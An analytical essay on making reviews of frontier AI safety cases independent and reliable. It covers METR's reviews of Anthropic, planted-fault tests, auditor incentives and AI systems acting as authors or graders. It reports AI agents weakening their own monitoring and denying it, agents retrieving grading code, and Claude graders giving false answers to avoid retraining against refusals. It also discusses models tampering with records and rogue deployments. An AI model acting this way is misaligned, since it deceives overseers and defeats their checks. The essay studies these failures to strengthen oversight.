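METR also attacked the argument, pointing out that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could also speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering and experiments and people only set the direction. It added that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that automation of AI research would give early warning about other fields. A reviewer who restated the claim would have noticed two versions of it. Anthropic wrote in its report's summary that the model was "far from" full automation, but in the section METR reviewed, it wrote only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

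METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly claiming that the model had automated a key field. It therefore gave separate ratings for the information provided, the quality of the reasoning, and whether it agreed with each claim. Other reviewers should do the same, because if they pass a weak case when its conclusion is true, the developer learns that a weak case is good enough and may later submit one whose conclusion is false.

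The extra evidence also arrived too late to help with the original decision. No model has months of public use before its release, and one that a company keeps for internal use may never have any.

### How much reviewers catch

Both of these reviews found serious problems, but we can't tell from their results how many they missed. Medical journals have tried to measure this by planting errors in papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses, and on average the reviewers noticed two. Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a similar test in 2008 with three papers that each contained nine major errors. Reviewers found about three per paper, and training them made little difference.

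The volunteers were unpaid and worked for a few hours, so a paid team with three months should do better. But the experimenters were not there to argue back, and the dishonest author of a safety case can explain errors away.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to when they all miss the same faults. If each reviewer has a 25 percent chance of noticing any given fault, six working separately will together find about 82 percent. But suppose that half the faults are easy, so that each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing each one, and that none of the six has the knowledge to see the other half. The average reviewer still finds 25 percent of all the faults, but the six together find only about 49 percent. Someone with different expertise, such as a person who has broken into real control networks, would therefore help more than another reviewer like the first six.

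AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on every draft, but early tests of them were discouraging. In May 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of the errors, and only about 6 percent of the errors it reported were among the known ones. Later that year researchers built a test called FLAWS by planting errors that undermined papers' main claims. GPT-5 included the planted error among its ten best guesses 39 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a company should test the model it uses for review on faults planted in its own safety cases rather than rely on either figure.

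### Planting faults in a safety case

Physicists have tried this on a much larger scale. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave collaborations secretly added a fake signal to the detectors. Their colleagues knew this might happen but not when. Hundreds of them spent months analysing the signal and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned the signal was fake. The exercise showed that the whole process, from the instruments to the final arguments over wording, could find a real signal. It also gave everyone a reason to be careful with later signals, since any of them might be another test.

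Someone other than the authors and reviewers could plant ten faults in the copy of the safety case that the reviewers receive. The planted faults should resemble those that dishonest people introduce, such as a missing run, a one-sided citation or a blank answer counted as "no", each with a plausible excuse. If the reviewers find six of the ten, their catch rate is about 60 percent. If they also find nine faults that nobody planted, there were probably about 15 unplanted faults, and about six are still there.

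Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate. If the reviewers find six, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 26 to 88 percent, leaving between about one and 25 real faults. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. But if the reviewers find none of the ten, the approver knows their clean verdict is worth very little.

The person who plants the faults should publish a hash commitment to a list of them before the review begins. This ensures that somebody can remove them all before the decision, and it prevents an author from claiming that a real falsification was part of the exercise.

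### Assigned critics and real ones

Managers often appoint a devil's advocate, a colleague whose job is to argue against the group. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments and found that people generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed led their groups to produce more and better ideas than assigned critics did, even when the critics made similar arguments. A related experiment suggested that a devil's advocate can prompt people to think of more reasons for what they already believe.

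These experiments were short and measured ideas and decisions rather than how many faults people found. The results are still plausible for safety cases, because everyone in the meeting knows that an assigned critic will stop objecting when it ends. A company should look first for people who already doubt the conclusion, such as anyone who has signed a dissent. If there are none, a devil's advocate is better than no critic.

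Some companies ask the engineer who writes a safety case to argue against it too. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, from BlackBerry QNX, which sells software for safety-critical systems, describes asking that engineer to argue that the system is unsafe and to record every doubt. The company reports that this puts confirmation bias to good use. That makes sense for an honest engineer who is naturally fond of their own work. A dishonest one would list objections that are easy to answer, so the method helps against motivated reasoning but hardly at all against bad faith.

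### What makes a red team independent

A red team is a group told to make the system or the argument fail. The developer can weaken the team without lying, by controlling what it attacks, how long it has, who is on it or what happens to its findings.

The red team should decide its own scope. If the developer of the puzzle-solving model lets the team use only the public chat page, the team can't test the model with the tools a serious attacker would add. The approver should set the team's budget, including computing time, before the team finds anything. Otherwise the developer can give the team a weekend for work that needs a month, or end the exercise when the results become awkward.

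The red team's members should not come from the evaluation team or expect to go back to it, and the head of evaluations should have no say in their pay. They will need help from people who know the system well. Those people can answer questions without having any control over the conclusions.

Like signed dissents, the red team's findings should reach the approver unedited. Outside reviewers need similar protection for their reports to the public. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, but it let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

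### Defensiveness and delay

An engineer who expects a hostile review may become defensive and write down fewer doubts, since each one gives the critics something to use. That would be a loss, given that half of the defeaters in the DeepMind review came from DeepMind. The reviewers recommend a no-blame culture in which people see challenge as healthy, and they want safety cases to list the company as the author rather than named employees. Company authorship should make criticism less personal, but it could also hide who vouched for what. The company can still keep an internal record of each person's contribution.

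It also helps to reward authors for the doubts they disclose, so that an honest author has little to fear from a hostile reviewer. When a reviewer finds a serious problem, it should count in the author's favour if the author had already listed it, and heavily against the author if they knew about it and left it out.

Delay is harder to avoid. METR's review took just over seven weeks from its official start to the versions it sent Anthropic in late April, when Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for months. The DeepMind review took three months for a single round of criticism. The reviewers say they soon saw what was missing and, with closer contact, could have rejected the case early and asked for better information. A developer can save more time by having reviewers attack the argument before anyone runs the tests. In the puzzle example, reviewers could have thought of the stolen password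 in an afternoon, and it would have changed the whole test plan.

A company in a hurry may also answer doubts before anyone has time to consider them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers write a short argument that they understand the safety case, backed by tests of whether they can explain, challenge and revise it. They have not yet tried those tests on real decision-makers. A simpler version would be for the reviewer to ask the approver to explain, without notes, why each of the three most serious doubts is no longer a reason to stop.

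Reviewers can act in bad faith too. Under Assurance 2.0, a single open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, and a rival or a stubborn critic could raise doubts without limit. Goodenough and colleagues would stop when no further doubt is credible, but the two sides may disagree about when that is. One solution is to set a deadline in advance and require each doubt to come with an explanation of how it could change the decision. At the deadline, the approver decides each doubt that is still open and signs a reason for each decision. For a system that might kill many people, an approver who can't write a convincing reason should delay the release.

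## Choosing the reviewers, and what they may see and publish

When a developer chooses and pays its own reviewers, those who want more work soon learn that favourable verdicts bring it, so the developer doesn't need to ask for them. The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that four economists ran there with the state regulator.

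### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements.

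The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the others had four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

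Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, when only 19 percent were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The changes cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors in the new system still put 39 percent of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to worry about honest audits, because the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the study.

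Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new one. Their terms of work therefore affected their honesty, which is encouraging for anyone who must hire reviewers without knowing whom to trust.

The experiment could not measure how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can get around a flat fee by bribing the auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating them does little if lenient auditors still attract more clients. An AI company that copied only the central pool should not expect an 80 percent improvement.

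### What AI reviews could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund run by someone else, and the fund would pay reviewers the same fee whatever they concluded.

Random assignment is harder here than in Gujarat, which had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, because few organisations can review a safety case for an advanced AI model. But drawing at random from even three reviewers would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two strict reviewers would each pass a weak case 10 percent of the time and a lenient one would pass it 60 percent of the time. A developer that can choose will go to the lenient reviewer. If someone else draws the reviewer at random, the chance of a pass drops to about 27 percent. But if the developer can hide a rejection and try the other two, the chance rises to 68 percent, so the draw has to be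 public and binding.

A second team can repeat only some of a reviewer's work. A college could go back to the same chimney and measure the same gas. A second team can likewise repeat a reviewer's tests of a model, but it can't measure whether the risk of a catastrophe really was "low". Paying reviewers to agree with a second team would mostly teach them to guess what that team will write. It would be better to pay a bonus for finding planted faults, since whoever planted them knows the right answers.

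Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, so the experiment doesn't show what honest audits achieve when nobody has to act on them, as is the case with most AI reviews.

### Bias in honest auditors

Many of the Gujarat auditors were probably lying, but even a reviewer who is trying to be honest can favour the client. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that bad financial audits come mostly from unconscious bias rather than corruption. In one of their experiments, students played auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, and all of them read the same information about it. The researchers then offered them money for private estimates of the company's value that came close to those of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave figures about 30 percent higher than the buyers' auditors did.

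This is a reason for caution about the accuracy bonus in Gujarat. A bonus gives liars a reason to stop lying, but people who sincerely believe their biased estimates will expect to earn it anyway. Bias can also affect a risk report more than a gas reading, because the report depends so much on judgment. For AI reviews, changing who the reviewer works for therefore seems more important than rewarding accuracy.

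Disclosure is a weak remedy too. In later experiments by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more slanted advice than those who did not, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the added slant.

### METR's terms from 2025 to 2026

METR's reviews of AI companies show how the terms have changed. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. They still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and a company determined to manipulate the process could probably have done so.

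In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one received on 3 March that was not yet public. METR expected Anthropic to publish something with similar content, and promised to update its review if any changes affected its opinion. A company acting in bad faith could show reviewers one text and publish another, so a review should identify the exact text it covers, for example by its hash, and the company should list every later change.

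METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

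The companies had no right to approve this report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but METR disclosed other ways they could influence it. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public knowing. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

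The right to leave silently could distort a report even if every sentence in it were true. Suppose METR assessed ten companies, four of which had a serious problem, and three of those four left. The report would cover seven companies, one of them with a serious problem. Readers would put the rate at 14 percent when it was 40 percent. In the actual pilot, outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

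METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful reviewer should leave out weak claims, but readers cannot check whether METR was equally quick to drop those that flattered the companies.

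The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues gives some idea of what a veto does in practice, because Anthropic had one over it. After Anthropic commented on the draft, the reviewers kept all their conclusions and made only small changes to the wording and method. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to soften the review, but we can't tell from it whether the reviewers wrote more cautiously from the start because they knew about the veto.

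### Evaluators inside the company

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced different terms for future work. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

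Evaluators inside a company can notice things no document mentions, such as a monitoring tool that everyone ignores. They can also ask for a record on the day they learn it exists. Anyone trying to deceive them has to keep it up for months, rather than for the length of an interview.

But working beside people every day makes it harder to accuse them of anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and those supervisors have had this problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

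METR soon produced a report under this arrangement. It studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). The work had therefore begun two months before the announcement. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

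Readers cannot see most of what led METR to this view. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used that right well by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

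METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a greater loss to outsiders, because a second group of experts might interpret the evidence differently. Outsiders would lose little by relying on METR's summary if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

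### The British request for the full report

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists the lack of legal powers to gain access to models among the gaps in British regulation, and has a section on independent verification of companies' safety claims. Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. According to Faisal, Byrne wanted it by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction.

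Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, recognising the case for not publishing the material but arguing that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

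Anthropic's reason deserves some weight on safety as well as commercial grounds. If fast progress in AI is dangerous, publishing the methods that produced it could make the danger worse. Anthropic also says that some safety information would help malicious actors. Each extra copy of sensitive material gives attackers another chance to steal it, and they can target reviewers. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

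A company with real secrets might also doubt a committee's promise of confidentiality. In 2018 another Commons committee forced a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and then published about 250 pages of them. The public arguably benefited from their release.

These reasons support keeping the material from competitors and the public. They are much weaker reasons for withholding it from one more body that has secure premises and no competing product. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute could read the full text and tell the committee whether each redaction fits the company's stated reason and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. That would not satisfy a committee that wants to judge for itself, but the company and the reviewer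 it chose would no longer be the only ones who have compared the redactions with the conclusions.

### Evidence or verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, favours publishing evidence instead of verdicts. Readers who can check the evidence themselves depend less on the reviewer's honesty. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an honest reviewer would judge it correctly 90 percent of the time. A favourable verdict from an honest reviewer should raise the reader's confidence to 90 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the reviewer would approve the claim whatever it found, the same verdict should raise confidence only to about 72 percent.

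An unfavourable verdict would still be right 90 percent of the time in this example, because a reviewer that always approves would not have given it. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore more persuasive than its agreement, at least to someone who suspects that METR is too friendly. The finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable, because it worries safety researchers but might please investors.

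Evidence alone is not enough, though, because most company board members and members of parliament can't interpret an AI agent's logs. The practical answer is to publish both the evidence and the reviewer's assessment of it, and to keep them separate. The Frontier Risk Report did this to some extent by setting out six key facts separately from METR's assessment of them. When a company redacts the facts, the reviewer can still state what kind of evidence is missing, which conclusion it supports, and how confident the reviewer would be in that conclusion without it.

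### How independent is METR?

The sharpest criticism of the embedding plan came from the blogger SE Gyges (2026), a month before the October announcement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because of social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit.

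Gyges also describes METR's financial connections to AI companies. He says METR takes no cash from them for its work but does accept tokens, meaning free use of their models. METR confirms on its website that companies have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. He also traces a $10 million grant to METR back through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits he can't prove it.

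METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need any one company's support to survive. That total does not show whether the donors are independent of Anthropic. The problem of free tokens is easy to fix, because a central fund could buy them at the normal price.

Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can remove the evaluators whenever it likes. More staff would solve the first problem. The second is more serious, because METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that the need to keep companies cooperating had already affected what METR published.

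Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In November METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer that existed only to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish either result. METR seems to be a useful check on mistakes and moderate slanting, but it would be much less reliable if Anthropic's leaders decided to deceive it.

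Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators support part of Gyges' case. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that studies the most advanced models depends on the few companies that can give it access to them, so by that standard no voluntary evaluator is fully independent.

### Comparing the remedies

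Each of the proposals below deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | All the qualified reviewers may share the same friends and assumptions |
| Pooled funding | Rewarding a favourable verdict with money | The company can still reward it with access |
| Cooling-off periods | Offering the reviewer a job | Friendships, and a small pool of experts that becomes smaller |
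| Several separately chosen teams | Winning over the only reviewer | Every team may see the same selected records |
| A body that audits auditors | Careless or dishonest reviews | Somebody has to keep that body honest |
| Statutory access | Refusing, delaying or ending a review | The state may lack expertise, or have its own reasons to want a certain answer |

Who chooses the teams matters more than how many there are. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and has had early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators add expertise, but a company that picks every team can pick several friendly ones. It would be better if the company chose one team, a regulator chose another, and an organisation critical of the company chose a third. Each team should publish separately, so that none has to soften its findings to reach an agreed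 text.

Cooling-off periods probably deserve more attention than they get. A reviewer at a non-profit might earn several times as much at the company under review, and would know that a hostile report could ruin their chances of being hired there. To deal with a similar problem in accounting, American law generally bars an audit firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Embedded AI evaluators would be obvious people for the company to hire, so a two-year wait seems more suitable for them. Some good candidates would turn the work down, so the fund would have to pay evaluators well.

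The history of accounting also shows why the people who oversee auditors need watching. In 2002 Congress created a body with power to decide who can audit public companies, and to investigate and fine those auditors. In 2015 one of its staff left to join the accounting firm KPMG and took confidential plans showing which of the firm's audits the body would inspect. Staff still at the body later leaked more. KPMG staff used the information to improve their files before the inspectors came, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. A cooling-off period before staff could join an audit firm might have prevented the first leak. Choosing the audits to inspect at random, at the last moment, would have made any leak less useful.

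Only access required by law deals with Gyges' complaint that the company can end the review. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission, in some circumstances, appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. A national law has less force when the company, its staff and its computers are abroad, which may be a problem for the British committee. A regulator with legal access may also not know what to ask for. The most useful arrangement would combine a legal right of access with a rotating group of outside experts who use it.

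Companies could agree now, without waiting for such a law, to pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the reviewers. A company that did this alone would face more scrutiny than its rivals. That is a reason for governments to require it of all companies, and a reason to give credit to any company that goes first.

### Contract terms to ask for

Until a law exists, the contract between the company and the reviewer decides most of this. The time limits below are suggestions.

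| Subject | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Selection | An outside body picks the reviewer, by lot where more than one is qualified. |
| Payment | The fee is fixed and in a separate account before work starts. Free use of models counts as payment. |
| Conflicts | Reviewers hold no shares in the company, disclose close relationships with its staff, and take no job there for two years. |
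| Announcement | Both sides announce the review when it starts. If either side withdraws, the reviewer can say so and explain why. |
| Access | The reviewer can ask for any relevant record or interview. The company gives its reasons for a refusal in writing, and the reviewer can publish a list of refusals. |
| Version | The review gives the hash of the document it covers. The company lists any later changes. |
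| Comments | The company has two weeks to point out errors, in writing. The reviewer publishes a list of the changes it made in response. |
| Publication | The company has no veto, and the contract sets a latest date for publication. |
| Redactions | The contract lists the permitted grounds. The review marks each redaction, gives its ground, and states whether a conclusion depends on the missing text. An outside arbitrator settles disputes. |
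| Full text | A named public body receives the unredacted review on the day of publication. |
| Rotation | No evaluator stays inside the company for more than a year at a time. |
| Ending access | The company can end access early only for a serious breach, such as a leak, and the arbitrator decides whether one has occurred. |
| Reporting danger | No confidentiality clause prevents the reviewer from telling the authorities about a crime or a serious danger to the public. |

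## When some of the authors are AI systems

Contracts like this one bind people and organisations. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work behind a safety case, and some of them belong to the same family as the model under review.

### How much of the work AI does

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic wrote that no critical part of its research commonly ran on Claude without frequent human participation and review. It gave this as one reason the risk was low, and expected the reason to weaken. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to The Next Web. Claude models also review code changes, monitor records of internal AI use, and screen training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the code review.

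AI also searches records that are too large for people to read. When Anthropic found that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' chats, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check what people had typed in about 133 million exchanges. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

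That is reassuring about the flagged conversations, but Anthropic was relying on Sonnet 5 for the rest. Reading a random sample of the rest would not help much. If staff read 300 and found nothing, as many as 1 percent of the 133 million, or 1.3 million, could still be harmful. Staff would learn more by adding a few hundred invented harmful conversations and counting how many Sonnet 5 flags. Sonnet 5 had no obvious reason to protect the contractors, so the main worry here is honest error.

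Sometimes a model checks its own work. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe a method in which Claude briefly assesses, after each reply, whether the conversation involves misuse by the user. At a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, it caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged. The extra check takes little compute, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the 78 percent measures agreement with another AI, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed, and the method has not been tested on a model that has its own reasons to hide something.

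### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes about two pages by Claude on the section about misalignment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The company asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 was one of the main models assessed in the section, and it acknowledged this conflict of interest at the start of its review.

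Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

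Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail.

The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise. People at Anthropic can look up whether the mechanism failed, so that criticism is useful even if Claude is untrustworthy. The judgment "largely faithful" is much harder to check, because it depends on how thoroughly Claude searched and whether it would have reported everything it found.

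Claude's review was not independent, but Claude could compare the text with internal records, which Jurkovic and colleagues could not do in their independent outside review.

Anthropic could make the next AI review more convincing by publishing the share of planted faults that Claude finds. It should also say in advance how many reviews it will run, and publish them all. A model from another developer could provide a second opinion. If that model's weights are public, Anthropic could run it on its own computers without sending any secrets out.

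### Why good faith is harder to assume

An employer can usually judge a person's honesty partly from years of past conduct. AI models have much shorter records, and some include false statements. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had weakened its internal safety monitoring. One agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that this happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes a separate OpenAI account of five agents that changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July.

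OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the October cases. They may not have involved any intent to deceive, but a reviewer has a problem either way. An agent that writes evaluation code often also writes the note describing its changes, so someone has to compare that note with a log the agent cannot edit. If a model may have seen the grading code, its score is no longer good evidence until someone repeats the test with a different grader.

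An experiment by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* shows an AI grader's motives more clearly. They collected 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a surveillance system. AI graders had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. But the graders also learned that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

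Five Claude models gave the wrong answer 62 to 86 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence but left the records unchanged, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86 to 17 percent and Opus 4.8's fell from 74 to 3 percent. In some cases the grader acknowledged in its written reasoning that the true answer was "no" before answering "yes". This is bad faith in the sense used here, although many people would sympathise with the motive.

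Four models from other developers were wrong only 1 to 14 percent of the time. This does not show that they are more honest, because Lynch and colleagues chose records involving values that Claude models often defend and did not search as hard for values that might sway other models.

A developer can use the same trick as a test by giving a grader the same records twice with opposite consequences. An honest grader's answers should stay about the same.

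### Counting AI contributors

Suppose the developer in the puzzle example assigns most of the work to AI.

| Role | How a fault could help a false result pass |
|---|---|
| Writes the testing software | Leaves out a tool that the model under test needs |
| Takes the test | Fails on purpose |
| Grades the answers | Marks solved puzzles as failures |
| Searches the transcripts | Overlooks the runs that went well |
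| Drafts the safety case | Leaves out the most serious doubt |
| Reviews the draft | Raises no objection |

If the same model fills all six roles, it counts as one contributor and is a minimal cut set by itself. Its copies don't need to conspire, because they share weights and so tend to share blind spots and preferences.

Different model versions from one developer should usually count as one contributor too. All five Claude graders in the experiment were biased in the same direction, so a majority vote would have increased the error rate. If each had erred independently at its measured rate, the majority would have been wrong about 93 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the worst single grader.

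A dishonest manager needs willing human accomplices, but may be able to tell an AI assistant what to do. Lynch and colleagues also simulated a company founder who wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Still, Chubu Electric's staff objected to what their department was doing, and a compliant AI assistant might not have. It is safest to count AI assistants together with anyone who can instruct them unobserved.

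### Evidence that two models fail independently

Using models from two developers probably helps, but the models may have learned from much of the same text, and some developers train their models on the output of other developers' models. Each model's error rate is not enough to show that their errors are independent, because that also depends on how often both models miss the same fault.

Suppose an outsider plants 400 false grades and each of two models misses 40 of them, or 10 percent. If the models fail independently, about four false grades should get past both. If 24 get past both, the second model catches only 16 of the 40 that the first missed, or 40 percent, although it catches 90 percent overall.

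A test with 50 planted faults is too small to show whether two models miss faults independently. Two independent models of this quality would have no misses in common about 61 percent of the time, but models that miss the same faults three times as often would still have none in common about 22 percent of the time.

Planted faults measure a model's skill better than its honesty, so the test should also include questions on which a model might be biased toward a particular answer. If changing the stated consequences shifts both models' answers on the same items, the two models should count as one contributor. A good result applies only to the kinds of question in the test, and a model might recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

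### Could the model have faked the evidence?

Anthropic asked after each of the three main claims in its 2025 pilot report whether deception by Claude Opus 4 could have distorted the evidence, and each time answered that this was unlikely.

| Main claim | Why Anthropic thought deception was unlikely | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks | Anthropic had trained it hard to do well, faking unreliability would limit how widely people used it, and earlier models had been unreliable too | Opus 4 did not hold back during training |
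| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | It would have had to recognise tests without visible reasoning, and show almost no sign of a deceptive motive elsewhere | The first claim, and reasoning text that shows enough of what the model is doing |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | It would have had to behave well in hundreds of simulated situations without a slip | The second claim, and a wide enough range of tests |

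The first answer is the strongest, mainly because of the record of earlier models. The argument about limited use is weaker because it assumes that a deceptive model would want people to use it widely, when it might prefer to seem harmless.

The second answer relies heavily on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic admitted that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Misunderstandings about this inside the company became clear only when METR, an outside group, asked questions. So the people answering the deception question may have been relying on a mistaken belief.

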